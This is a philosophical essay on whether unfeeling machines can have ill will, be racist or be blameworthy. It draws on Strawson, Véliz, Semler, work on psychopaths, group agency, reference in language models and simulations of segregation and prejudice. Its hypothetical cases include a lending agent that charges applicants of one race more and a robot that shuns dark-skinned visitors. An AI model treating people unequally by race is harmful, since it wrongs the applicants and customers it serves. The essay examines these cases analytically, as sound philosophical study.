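If somebody treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of spite, but you will resent it less. P. F. Strawson (1962) used this example in *Freedom and Resentment* to show how much people care about the attitudes behind what others do to them. We expect some goodwill or regard from the people we deal with, and we resent conduct that shows ill will, contempt or indifference. Strawson mentions "contemptuous disregard of my existence" alongside a wish to injure, so on his account we can reasonably resent someone who never wanted to hurt us.

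Strawson also distinguishes excuses from exemptions. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" are excuses. They suggest that this injury showed no bad attitude, but we still expect regard from the person. "He's only a child" is an exemption, because it removes that expectation. We then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, which, according to teaching material from the Open University, cannot include the full range of feelings that people have towards one another. Someone who says that an algorithm can't be racist because it has no opinions is claiming an exemption for it.

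Whether machines deserve the exemption depends on what an agent must understand before its conduct can show ill will or disregard. It must at least know what it is doing. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because a supplier mislabelled the bottle shows no ill will. According to De Mesel's *P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility*, Strawson later made knowledge a condition of responsibility, along with the ability to do otherwise. But an agent might know that an act will hurt someone without knowing that this is bad for the person, or know both without seeing any reason to refrain. A torturer has to know that pain is bad for his victim, since that is why he inflicts it, but his ill will doesn't seem to require the thought that torture is wrong.

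### Véliz's argument from pain

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that an agent that has never felt anything cannot understand enough to have good or ill will. Her example is a moral zombie, which, like the landlord's zombie twin, does everything a person would do, good or bad, but feels nothing. She thinks algorithms are similar, because they help decide who gets a job or goes to jail, and there isn't enough evidence that they feel anything. The similarity is only partial, since algorithms match people in only some tasks.

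Philosophers usually require a moral agent to be autonomous, accountable or both, and Véliz argues that algorithms are neither. Autonomy in this sense means governing oneself in response to reasons, not just acting without human help, which a tornado also does. She imagines a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. In her view, the struggle is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason, because the robot has no desire to relieve the person's arms and no idea what aching arms feel like. A full moral zombie would imitate us better. But if a woman asked it to get off her foot because it was hurting her, Véliz doubts that it would be responding to her reason when it stepped back.

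To be accountable is to be answerable to others for how one treats them, which requires recognising their claims. Véliz holds that this takes some sense of what it is like to be harmed, though not necessarily in the same way, since someone who has never given birth can feel for a woman in labour. To an agent that had never felt anything, values would be only "items on a list", perhaps with numbers for their importance. This fairly describes the invented agent that put a weight w on every death and spared fifty people when w was 0.1. For Véliz, that agent doesn't value the people it spares, an agent with w at −0.1 bears no ill will towards the people it kills, and neither is a proper target of praise or blame.

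Some of Véliz's examples are dated. She describes algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by targeting people in poor postcodes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. These algorithms, she says, cannot wonder whether it is right to prey on vulnerable people, and no one can persuade them with good reasons. A language model may now refuse such a task, explain why, and change its answer when a user argues with it. Véliz could reply that the model is still following proxies for morality. In her example, a program designed to avoid making people cry would go wrong when a child needed a vaccination. But a language model has not simply memorised a list of rules and exceptions, and it can usually work out why the vaccination is justified. Her case against such a machine depends mostly on her claim about pain.

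Véliz's account of ill will also depends mostly on that claim. She quotes Nomy Arpaly, who defines ill will as responsiveness to "sinister reasons", meaning reasons on which it is never moral to act. The agent with w at −0.1 seems to fit this definition, because it counts a death in a plan's favour. To exclude it, Véliz has to say that nothing counts as a reason for a being without feelings. She appeals to Hume's view that beliefs move nobody to act morally without a desire or passion, but this helps her only if that desire or passion has to be felt.

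### Semler's four capacities

Semler imagines a team that gives a robot every ability it can except consciousness, and asks whether the robot would lack anything that moral agency requires. She examines four capacities: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. She covers action briefly because, on most theories, an agent can have beliefs, desires and intentions without feeling them.

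A toddler can act but is not a moral agent, because it has no concept of moral wrongness. Semler takes having a concept to be, roughly, the ability to use it accurately and flexibly. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Pain is a harder case, and she separates two concepts of it. We get a first-personal concept of pain from feeling it, and use a third-personal concept when we think about pain in others. The robot would have only the third-personal concept. It would know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

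The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees, and compares wrongness to the colour red. A blind woman with a device that detected the frequency of light could name colours correctly, but she would not grasp how certain colours relate to happiness or calm. Rodogno thinks an agent without moral emotions would have a similarly incomplete grasp of wrongness. Semler replies that denying the blind woman has the concept of red is too strict. She could also learn which colours calm people, and why.

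Equality may be a more important concept than pain for understanding racial discrimination. An applicant who pays too much for a loan and never finds out may suffer no pain from it, yet the lender has treated her unfairly. An agent seems to need a concept of equality to understand why this is wrong, and Semler counts equality among the abstract concepts that don't depend on experience. Véliz could answer that equality matters only to beings whose lives can feel better or worse. Even if she is right, an agent might know this about people without having such a life itself.

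Responsiveness to moral reasons involves noticing what is morally relevant, treating it as a reason, and being able to change one's decision accordingly. In Semler's example, a man's quickest way home would injure a bystander. He must notice this, count it against that route, and be able to take the longer one. People often feel the pull of such reasons, but Semler argues that responsiveness doesn't require this feeling, and that fear and frustration can make people's decisions worse. The lending agent does badly by this standard because its offers don't change to match its statements about race and credit, not because it feels nothing.

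Semler describes moral understanding using six abilities listed by the philosopher Alison Hills. Suppose it is wrong to charge a loan applicant more because of her name, and the reason is that her name has no bearing on whether she will repay. Someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. Given the reason, they can conclude that the act is wrong, and if told only that the act is wrong, they can give the reason. They can also do both in a similar case, such as a lender who charges more because of an accent. None of these abilities seems to require experience. A language model can show most of them in conversation, which may suggest that the list is too easy to satisfy. But Semler treats understanding as only one of the conditions, and an agent that could explain perfectly why the act is wrong would still need to be able to act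 on that explanation.

### Empathy, motivation and a little experience

Elisa Aaltola thinks that moral agency also requires affective empathy, which is sharing someone's feelings. Cognitive empathy is working out what those feelings are. Her evidence is that psychopaths are good at cognitive empathy but poor at affective empathy, while autistic people, who can be good moral agents, tend to show the reverse. Semler answers that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly. If they are not moral agents, the cause might be their poor self-control and planning rather than their lack of affective empathy. Both groups have some feelings, so comparing them provides little direct evidence about an agent that has none.

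Véliz's remark about childbirth suggests that moral understanding may require only a little experience, from which we can extrapolate. Semler doubts that we gain moral understanding by extrapolating from our own feelings. A person with depression could reasonably object if a friend claimed to understand it because she had once been sad. Conversely, people who have never been refugees can see that being one matters morally, and we can know that it is wrong to hurt an octopus without being able to imagine its suffering. These examples show that we don't need to have had the particular experience, but because everyone in them is conscious, they don't show that someone could understand without any experience. Semler acknowledges this and says that her claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness.

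Semler's reply about motivation is less convincing. Véliz says that when we think about hurting someone, imagining their pain makes us hold back. Semler responds that most philosophers reject psychological egoism, here the theory that people always act to get pleasure or avoid pain for themselves. But someone who rejects egoism can still believe that feelings motivate us. A man who jumps into a river because he is horrified to see a child drowning is acting for the child's sake, not to end his own horror, but he might not have jumped if he had not felt it. Semler's better argument is that an unconscious agent could simply desire that others do well. It might even have fewer selfish desires, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying them.

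Semler also expects some readers to object that the robot she describes is not a genuine moral agent. She accepts that her argument won't persuade people who hold theories of responsibility in which emotions are central, such as Strawson's and David Shoemaker's. She says other objectors must explain what the robot is missing. This shifts the burden of proof but doesn't show that the robot is responsible. She concludes only that such a robot is possible in principle, and she thinks the necessary capacities will be difficult to engineer.

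### Psychopaths and contempt

Psychopaths are a useful test case because they can plan and reason but seem unable to recognise moral reasons. The philosophical debate mostly concerns an idealised psychopath, who is generally rational but cannot see anyone else's pain as a reason not to hurt them. Actual people with the diagnosis may be different. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, warns that there are few studies of psychopaths' moral reasoning, that the findings conflict, and that researchers don't know whether psychopaths believe the moral judgements they report.

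Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, argues that even the idealised psychopath can show contempt. He has no grasp of moral standing, so he cannot think "your moral standing is no reason for me to stop", but he can think "your pain is no reason for me to stop". Talbert compares him with an ordinary wrongdoer who could have recognised your moral claims but never thought about them. Both knowingly injure you because it helps them get what they want. Talbert thinks the wrongdoer's unused ability to recognise those claims is too small a difference to make resentment fitting towards only one of them.

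Gary Watson takes a position between blaming psychopaths and exempting them. According to Talbert, Watson thinks cruelty is attributable to psychopaths because they reflect on what they do and some enjoy causing pain. But he thinks we can't hold them accountable, because they lack the capacity for mutual recognition that makes moral demands intelligible. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* uses the same distinction, in which an act is attributable to someone if it expresses their character, while being accountable for it makes them an appropriate target of resentment and punishment.

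Shoemaker, too, separates kinds of responsibility, and exempts psychopaths from accountability because they don't respond to the reasons that other people's feelings provide. If a psychopath recognises your distress as a reason to stop but doesn't care, the exemption looks too generous, since we blame callous people for not caring. If he can't recognise it as a reason at all, the exemption is more plausible, but then we need to know why a lack of feeling should prevent him from doing so. An unfeeling machine raises the same problem. Baxter, in *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, also denies that psychopaths are responsible, and lists other grounds philosophers have given, including a lack of moral understanding and a lack of personhood.

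*Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014) argues that psychopaths do not deserve full blame even if they know what morality requires, because it matters how they came to know it. If someone learned the rule against harm without appreciating what it means to cause distress, breaking the rule has less serious content for that person than for others. This is a problem for Semler's robot, which knows that "causing pain is bad" but might know it only as a chess player knows that bishops move diagonally. The abilities Hills describes partly answer the worry, because they require explanations and not just rules. Whether they answer it fully depends on whether someone could explain why pain is bad without appreciating, in Levy's sense, what it means to cause it.

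Dana Nelkin goes further than Watson and denies that psychopaths are even cruel. She uses his example of Psychlops, a simple creature whose only practical judgements are that things are tasty and therefore worth eating. If it eats you, its behaviour implies that your death doesn't matter, but it is ferocious rather than malicious. Nelkin concludes that a lack of respect is not the same as disrespect, and doubts that psychopaths can show any more ill will than Psychlops does. She also argues that a psychopath who happened to enjoy seeing people have a good time would not be kind, because he would not be acting for their sake, so by symmetry one who enjoys seeing them suffer should not count as cruel.

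Talbert replies that the cheerful psychopath would at least be amiable, and that something like gratitude towards him would be appropriate. He also thinks Nelkin's argument would excuse many ordinary wrongdoers, because if cruelty requires a judgement about the victim's moral standing, then people who could make such judgements but don't are not cruel either. That seems right. The symmetry between cruelty and kindness is also doubtful, because a torturer who enjoys pain is a standard example of cruelty, but enjoying company is not a standard example of kindness.

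Talbert's argument doesn't apply unchanged to machines, because psychopaths have feelings and live among other people. Following Watson, he stresses that they can endorse the pain they cause and set themselves against others' aims. The planner that builds solar farms has one goal and makes only judgements connected with it, so it is closer to Psychlops than to a psychopath. The lending agent makes judgements about many matters and deals with its customers in writing, so it is somewhat closer to the psychopath, though it isn't clear that it endorses anything.

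### Whether disregard requires the ability to regard

It seems that an agent can disregard people only if it can take them into account. Rain can spoil a wedding, for example, but it doesn't disregard the guests. Many machines could meet this condition if it requires only that they represent people's interests and give them weight in a decision. If it requires recognising that people have moral claims, psychopaths don't meet it, and machines may not either.

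Disregard is easier to identify when it is selective. An agent that ignores everyone's interests might be unable to take them into account. But if the lending agent warns only applicants of one race about hidden fees, even when the warnings cost the bank money, it clearly can take people's interests into account.

Nelkin could reply that a weight is not regard, so the agent respects neither group. On this view, the agent is like a psychopath who enjoyed pleasing people of one race and had no interest in those of another. But even this psychopath would treat the groups differently because of race, and it would be strange to say that he had no racial attitude merely because he had never grasped a moral claim. Scott's definition of a racist attitude requires no moral understanding. Garcia's demands more, because he calls the lack of concern vicious, and it is doubtful that an agent has a vice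 if it could never have understood the corresponding virtue. Moral understanding therefore looks more important for blame than for having a racist attitude.

### Corporations

People blame companies, though a company feels nothing beyond what its members feel. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this practice in *Group Agency* (2011), arguing that a group can be an agent with its own attitudes, which may differ from those of most of its members. In an invented example, three directors of a letting company consider whether to refuse applicants from a minority.

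| Director | Does this group often fall behind with rent? | May the company refuse any group that often does? | Should it refuse this group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the last question, the company accepts the applicants. But suppose its rules require them to vote on the two premises instead and adopt the conclusion that follows. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the company adopts a policy of refusal that two of its three directors oppose. The policy belongs to the company in a way that it doesn't belong to most of its directors.

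List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgements about its options, and has enough control to act on those judgements. They do not include feeling among these conditions. Semler points out that defenders of a consciousness requirement can readily reply that a company still contains conscious people. In the example, everyone who votes could imagine being turned away.

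To separate the organisation from its members, suppose the company replaces its directors one by one with unconscious programs that vote the same way, while its rules and policy stay the same. If the company remains as blameworthy as before, its blameworthiness must depend on how it is organised. Many people would probably stop blaming the company at some point and ask who installed the programs. That reaction suggests that the members' understanding mattered all along, though it may only reflect that there is now a human being to blame. The case of corporations weakens the claim that whatever we blame must itself be conscious, but it doesn't show that we could blame something with no conscious parts, so Semler doesn't rest her argument on it.

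Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, makes more use of the analogy. Theories of collective agency often treat a group's intentions as functional states that others can interpret as intentions, and by this standard many artificial agents already have intentions. Gudmunsen also argues that moral agents need not be conscious, since we competently judge which non-humans are moral agents without knowing which are conscious. In Gudmunsen's view, a machine usually can't be responsible because somebody designed it, so it is not autonomous. Founders design companies too, but a company's members can later change its aims. Nobody designed the lending agent's racial tilt, but this doesn't make the agent autonomous, because it had no more say in the tilt than if an engineer had typed it in.

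### If a machine is racist but not to blame

In her thesis, Semler separates being able to act wrongly from being responsible for it. An agent can act wrongly if it is capable of intentional action and has moral concepts. To be responsible, it must also respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. Her examples of agents that can act wrongly without being responsible include children, Lennie in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and, tentatively, psychopaths. Lennie, who has a cognitive impairment, kills without meaning to and knows to some extent that he has done wrong. When a child punches a classmate, we call it wrong, and we seem to mean more than that it would be wrong if an adult did it.

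In her thesis, submitted in January 2025, Semler judged that existing AI systems met neither standard, because they lacked mental states and had only minimal moral competence. Systems have changed a good deal since then, and philosophers dispute her view that they lack mental states. Even if the lending agent meets neither standard, it could still treat applicants of one race worse, and if it has anything like beliefs, which she denies, it could have a racist attitude by Scott's definition. Calling it racist would then help to explain and predict what it does, and would give the bank a reason to retrain or withdraw it, but no reason to resent it. Véliz adds that locking up a robot would not punish it, because it does not value its freedom.

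Someone may still have to answer for the harm. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when an agent that is not responsible does something a normal human being would have been responsible for, and nobody else is fully responsible for it. Semler imagines a government that puts a child in charge of welfare benefits, and the child shares them out unfairly. Whoever appointed the child has clearly done wrong, but nobody is responsible for the unfair sharing itself. She thinks such a gap may be tolerable if those who made the appointment bear enough of the responsibility. It would be more worrying if many programmers had each contributed a little to an agent that then acted on its own.

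Véliz fears that if people blame algorithms, the people behind them will escape blame. She would hold responsible those who designed, programmed, commissioned, implemented and were supposed to supervise the system. This is a good reason not to let a bank excuse itself by blaming its software, but it doesn't show that machines cannot be blameworthy. Blaming a machine need not reduce the blame on people, just as a man who hires a thug is no less guilty because the thug is guilty too.

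How much blame the people behind the lending agent deserve depends on what they knew and could have found out. If the bank's managers discovered that the agent charged applicants of one race more and kept it because the loans were profitable, they showed the disregard that Garcia describes and made the agent's conduct their instrument. If they never compared its offers to applicants of different races, they were negligent, since they could easily have done so by changing the names on a few hundred test files. If they tested it carefully and found nothing, and the difference appeared only after a later update from the developer, they may not be to blame for the loans already made, and the developer may or may not be. The bank would still hold money that it should not have charged, and it could owe its customers a refund, much as a parent may owe a neighbour for a window that a toddler broke,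 although neither of them did anything blameworthy.

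## Whether prejudice needs relations with others: arguments and simulations

If prejudice can exist only within a society, a machine might lack it for reasons unrelated to feeling or moral understanding. A bank, its customers and the developers of its lending agent all belong to one society, but whether the agent itself has relations with others depends on what "relation to others" means. It could mean that the agent is dealing with others now, that it has a history among people that gives its concepts their content, or that it can make claims on others and respond to theirs.

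### Present dealings

A man who moves to a cabin in the woods because he despises a minority still despises it when he has nobody to discriminate against. People can also be prejudiced against groups whose members they have never met. In the 1940s the psychologist Eugene Hartley asked American students how they felt about various nationalities and ethnic groups, including three he had made up: the Danireans, the Pireneans and the Wallonians. Students who disliked real minorities tended to dislike the invented ones too.

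The same is true of machines, at least for their dispositions. An unused copy of the lending agent on a disk has no customers, but it would offer some customers worse terms if the bank switched it on. So prejudice doesn't seem to require present interaction. It may still require past interaction, since Hartley's students had grown up among people who sorted one another by nationality, and the man in the cabin had learned his contempt somewhere.

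### Addressing others and answering them

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Darwall describes two ways of getting a man off your foot. You can get him to see your pain as a bad thing that he can stop, or you can demand that he move because he has no right to stand there. The demand assumes that you have the authority to make it and that he is answerable to you. Darwall's subject is moral obligation, but one could extend his idea to define racism as a refusal to accept such demands from members of a certain race. On that account, only an agent that could accept demands could be racist.

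This fits some familiar cases, such as an official who investigates a white man's complaint and laughs at a Black man's. The lending agent might act similarly by reconsidering its offers when applicants of one race object and sending everyone else a form letter. But a landlord who throws away certain applications unread may be as racist as the official, even though he never hears a demand from anyone. A follower of Darwall can reply that the landlord could have listened. The requirement is then an ability to recognise moral claims, but the idealised psychopath lacks that ability and still seemed capable of contempt. The ability matters more for blame than for having the attitude.

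Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, who write about the ethics of robots, argue that whether people owe a robot moral consideration depends on how they live with it, and that nobody has to establish first that it has an inner property such as sentience. This is a view about how to treat robots, and extending it to prejudice would have an odd result. Suppose two branches of a bank run identical copies of the lending agent, and customers argue with it and take offence in one branch but treat it as a price list in the other. The extended view would imply that only the first copy had a racist attitude. The customers' reactions may affect how demeaning the agent's offers are, since that depends partly on social meaning, but they don't affect why the agent made them.

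### A category that people made

The nature of race makes a social history look more important. Until 1910, Virginia law counted people as "colored" if at least a quarter of their ancestry was Black. The legislature then lowered the fraction to a sixteenth, so a man with one Black great-grandparent and no other Black ancestry went from white to "colored" without any change in his body or family. Many philosophers, including Haslanger, conclude that social practices create races, though some argue that certain racial categories also match biological patterns of ancestry.

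A hypothetical robot has a camera but no language, and it is trained in a sealed laboratory where dark surfaces are often hot enough to damage its gripper. It learns to avoid them. When its engineers first admit visitors, it avoids those with dark skin. Those visitors may reasonably feel insulted, and the engineers should fix the behavior. But the robot is averse to dark surfaces rather than to a race, since it also avoids black coats and a white visitor covered in soot, and it approaches a Black visitor whose skin is light.

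With better training, the robot might learn to ignore coats and soot and to respond to a combination of facial features that matched a racial category in nearly every case. Even then, a racist who found out about the man's great-grandparent might start to treat him worse, whereas the information would not change how the robot treated him.

One might object that this requirement is too strict. If a recluse who had never heard of race attacked every dark-skinned person he met, most people would probably call him a racist without asking what concepts he had. But they would probably also assume he had picked up some idea of race, as almost everyone has. If they became convinced he reacted to dark skin exactly as he reacted to dark paint, many might call him dangerous or ill instead.

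### How a community gives thoughts their content

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued in the 1970s that what a person means or thinks depends partly on things outside that person's head. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain two of Putnam's examples. In one, the liquid that looks and tastes like water on the planet Twin Earth is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, speakers on Earth and Twin Earth had the same beliefs about their liquids, yet "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because each community had used the word for the liquid around it. In the other, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still say something false when they call an elm a beech, because they use "beech" for whatever tree experts use it for.

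Burge's best-known example is a man who tells his doctor that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so his belief is false. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and inner life, in a community that also uses "arthritis" for certain pains in the thigh. There his belief is true, and it is about a broader class of ailments rather than arthritis.

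Prejudice can vary in the same way. Suppose two landlords who are internally identical both think that "Ruritanians" are dirty, though neither could say exactly who counts as one. In the first landlord's country, the word refers to people of a certain ancestry whom everybody treats as a race, while in the second's it refers to anyone on a six-month work permit. If Burge is right, both landlords are prejudiced, but against different groups, and only the first has a belief about a race. So a machine's lack of social history casts more doubt on whether it could be racist than on whether it could be prejudiced.

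Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment (1987) makes the dependence on history look less plausible. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and by chance turns it into an exact duplicate of a man. A swamp duplicate of the landlord would open the post the next morning and reject the same families, though he had never met or heard of anyone. Davidson held that such a creature could not at first mean anything by its words, and on his view the duplicate has no thoughts about race. Many people find this hard to believe. They can say that the landlord and his duplicate share a racist attitude, and that history affects only how we should describe it. A defender of Davidson must still admit that the duplicate already has every disposition that will count as racist once he has lived among people long enough.

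This problem applies less to hostility to living things, because organisms exist whether or not any society classifies them. A machine alone on an island could encounter many goats and grasses, learn what they have in common and count their deaths as gains. Its category might differ from a biologist's, perhaps by leaving out seeds, but it would have had contact with organisms, much as people had contact with water before they knew any chemistry.

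### Whether human text supplies a history

A language model has never met anyone, but its developers have trained it on a large share of what people have written about race. Whether this training connects the model to the category is disputed. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes an influential argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that it does not. They take meaning to be a relation between the form of language, such as marks or sounds, and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They conclude that a system that learns only from form lacks this relation.

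Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the text in the training data is more than form, because it has a history. They imagine Luke, who knows nothing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano except one sentence, which falsely credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same words in the sand, they would say nothing about anyone. Luke differs from the ants because, by reading that sentence, he joined a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model trained on the same sentence might have joined it too. Mandelkern and Linzen think the way chatbots converse is some evidence that they belong to our linguistic community, but they don't claim to have settled the question. They also ask only whether a model's words refer, and leave aside whether the model itself refers to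 anything. That limits what their argument can show about prejudice, since a word can refer to a race without the system that printed it having any attitude towards that race.

The case that a model is connected to what its training text describes may be stronger for race than for water. Statutes, census forms and court rulings helped make people members of one race or another, whereas writing about water only describes it. A model trained on Virginia's law has therefore had contact with part of the practice of racial classification, as well as with descriptions of it.

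However, contact may not be enough. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that Putnam expected speakers to have certain intentions, such as to refer to the same stuff as other people. It adds that a causal link inherited from human language may not ground a model's words unless learning or selection has also given the model's states the right functions. For example, a parrot that repeats thermometer readings isn't forecasting the weather, even though the readings are causally linked to it.

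In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that language models' outputs mean nothing, however useful they are, because the models lack the intentions needed to give words meaning. If someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, only the speaker's intention settles whether the sentence is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, since any string of letters could belong to many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention helps determine which variety it belongs to.

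Racial words have the same ambiguity. "Asian" usually suggests South Asian ancestry in Britain and East Asian ancestry in the United States. If the lending agent writes that Asian applicants are unreliable, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that nothing settles which group it means. But the agent also sets rates. If it charges Patels more and Chens the same as everyone else, its conduct favours the British reading. They could answer that conduct reveals a meaning only if there was an intention behind it, which again raises the question of whether machines have attitudes at all. For those who accept a functional account of intention, human text and the agent's dealings with real applicants together make a reasonable case that its bias concerns race. The robot from the sealed laboratory has neither the text nor the dealings.

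*Technohybridism* (2026) observes that if communal usage helps to fix meaning, a technology that takes part in that usage can also change what words mean. For example, if a program drafts a bank's letters and describes certain neighbourhoods as "high-risk communities", readers may learn a new racial euphemism, whether or not the program meant anything.

### Separation without dislike

Simulations allow researchers to give agents relations with one another and almost nothing else. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling did this by hand with a row of 70 stars and zeros in random order. A symbol stayed where it was if at least half of its eight nearest neighbours were of its own kind, and otherwise moved to the nearest place that met this condition. At first, 26 symbols did not meet it. After two rounds of moves, the row had settled into six solid blocks, and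 on average 81.5 per cent of a symbol's neighbours were of its own kind. The rule required only 50 per cent, which a row of alternating stars and zeros would have satisfied.

Schelling got a similar result on a board of 208 squares, about a third of them empty. In the random starting pattern, on average 53 per cent of a zero's neighbours were zeros and 46 per cent of a star's were stars. After the moves, these shares rose to about five-sixths and four-fifths. He wrote that readers could repeat the experiment with pennies and nickels, which do not dislike each other.

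The rule isn't obviously prejudiced, because a person who followed it would accept a neighbourhood in which half the residents were of another race. Schelling calls such choices "discriminatory", but he means only that some conscious or unconscious awareness of the difference influences them. He concludes that one usually can't infer individual motives from a pattern of segregation. So if delivery robots end up serving racially separate districts, the pattern alone is poor evidence that any of them has a racist attitude.

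Schelling's model is also poor evidence about history. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an entry in the statistician Cosma Shalizi's online notebooks, calls the model beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation arose in America. Schelling left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and said that his mechanism might deserve only third place behind them on moral grounds.

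### Favouring one's own tag

Schelling fixed his symbols' rule in advance, but in 2006 the political scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published a model in which discrimination evolves. Agents live on a 50-by-50 grid and carry one of four arbitrary tags. Each has one rule for whether to help neighbours with its own tag and another for neighbours with a different tag. Helping lowers an agent's chance of reproducing by one percentage point and raises its neighbour's by three. Offspring inherit their parent's tag and rules, apart from rare mutations, and settle next to the parent. Agents that help only neighbours with their own tag come to outnumber the rest.

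This ethnocentrism depends largely on how the grid is arranged. Because offspring stay close to their parents, neighbours with the same tag are usually relatives, so helping agents with one's own tag is a rough way of helping family. When programmers let agents recognise relatives directly, agents that help only relatives largely displace those that help by tag. Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, found that agents cooperated more when he removed groups from the model, so they did not need ethnocentrism to cooperate.

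### A number called prejudice

The simulation most directly relevant to machines, in Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018), *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, gives each of 100 agents a level of prejudice. The agents play a game in which one can give another a benefit by losing 0.7 of that amount itself. Under this arrangement, called indirect reciprocity, the recipient never has to return the favour, but giving improves the donor's reputation, and agents with good reputations attract gifts from others.

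In the main experiment the agents belong to five equal sub-populations, each with a fixed trait. An agent's group consists of those that share both its trait and its level of prejudice, a number α that can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Everybody else is an outsider, including members of its own sub-population with a different α. When an agent decides whether to give to an outsider, it discounts the outsider's reputation:

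counted reputation = reputation × (1 − α)

Each agent has two reputations, both scored from −5 to +5. Its universal reputation ignores prejudice, while its reputation within its own group accounts for it. Giving raises both by one. A refusal lowers a reputation by one unless the recipient ranked below the donor, in which case the refusal counts as legitimate. The rule that comes to dominate is to help anyone who ranks level with the donor or higher and refuse anyone lower.

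Suppose a donor has a reputation of 3 on both measures and an α of 0.5, and meets an outsider with a reputation of 4. The donor discounts the outsider's reputation to 4 × 0.5 = 2, which is lower than its own, so it refuses to give. Its own group applies the same discount, regards the refusal as legitimate and leaves the donor's reputation within the group at 3. The universal measure uses the outsider's full reputation of 4, which is higher than the donor's, so the donor's universal reputation falls to 2. With α at zero, the donor would have given, and both its reputations would have risen to 4.

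The discount creates a double standard. To match a donor, an outsider needs a reputation equal to the donor's own divided by (1 − α). For this donor that is 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6, but the scale stops at 5, so the donor refuses every outsider. At an α of 0.25, the outsider would need exactly 4 and would get the gift.

When an outsider's reputation is negative, the formula raises it instead of lowering it. An outsider with a reputation of −4 counts as −2 when α is 0.5. A donor with a reputation of −3 would refuse this outsider if it were unprejudiced, but with the discount it ranks the outsider above itself and gives. At an α of 1 every outsider counts as zero, so a donor with a positive reputation refuses them all and a donor with a negative one helps them all. The article's text contains no separate rule for negative reputations. A higher α therefore does not always mean worse treatment, although Whitaker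 and colleagues did record refusals that happened only because of the discount.

### How the number spreads

After each generation of 5,000 games, each agent has a one-in-ten chance of copying another agent's strategy, including its α. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied, and small random mutations keep introducing new values. Every agent started with an α of zero. Within 10,000 generations, high values were common, and agents played and learned mostly within their own groups. Cooperation also increased, but mainly inside groups.

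Whitaker and colleagues attribute this to prejudiced agents keeping what they would otherwise have given to outsiders. They receive fewer gifts from outsiders as a result, but this hardly matters if they deal mostly with their own group, where their reputations are intact. As prejudiced groups grow, unprejudiced agents give more and more to outsiders who won't give back, which further increases the advantage of prejudice.

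The researchers then fixed how often agents dealt with their own group and how often they learned from it. Very different societies reached about the same overall level of cooperation, 0.7, but their levels of prejudice varied widely.

| Chance of playing within one's group | Chance of copying within one's group | Average α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
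| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.7 |

Prejudice stayed low when agents dealt mainly with outsiders, because they depended on their universal reputations. Learning from the whole population also lowered average prejudice, although highly prejudiced agents still appeared occasionally. In a population that began fully prejudiced, having more sub-populations helped to reverse the prejudice, but only when nine games in ten were with outsiders. With two sub-populations, a split of 90 agents to 10 produced much more prejudice than an even split. Prejudice became established in the small group first, where a single successful prejudiced agent was more likely to be copied, and then spread to the large one.

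Changes in α therefore depend on relations between the agents, even though the agents feel and understand nothing. Cardiff University's press release for the study, *Could AI robots develop prejudice on their own?* (2018), contrasts this with algorithms that pick up racism from human records, and quotes Whitaker as saying that autonomous machines able to copy one another could be susceptible to prejudice. This is a fair warning to engineers whose devices share power or bandwidth, but the fixed traits in the simulation are arbitrary. If each device's trait were its owner's district in a city with segregated housing, the devices could deprive one race of electricity without having any notion of race.

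The simulation also assumes that an agent judging a refusal to help considers the reputation of the agent that was refused. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, describe mixed evidence on whether people use such information. This makes the simulation a doubtful guide to human history, though engineers could program machines to use the information. Favouritism also does not require a number like α. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, trace it to groups whose members share information about reputations only with one another.

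### What the number stands for

Whitaker and colleagues chose the variable α, set its range and named it "prejudice". Natural selection in the simulation could only raise or lower α. Every run would have come out the same if they had called it "caution about references from strangers". The experiments therefore show when discounting outsiders is advantageous, but whether that discounting is prejudice depends on how prejudice is defined.

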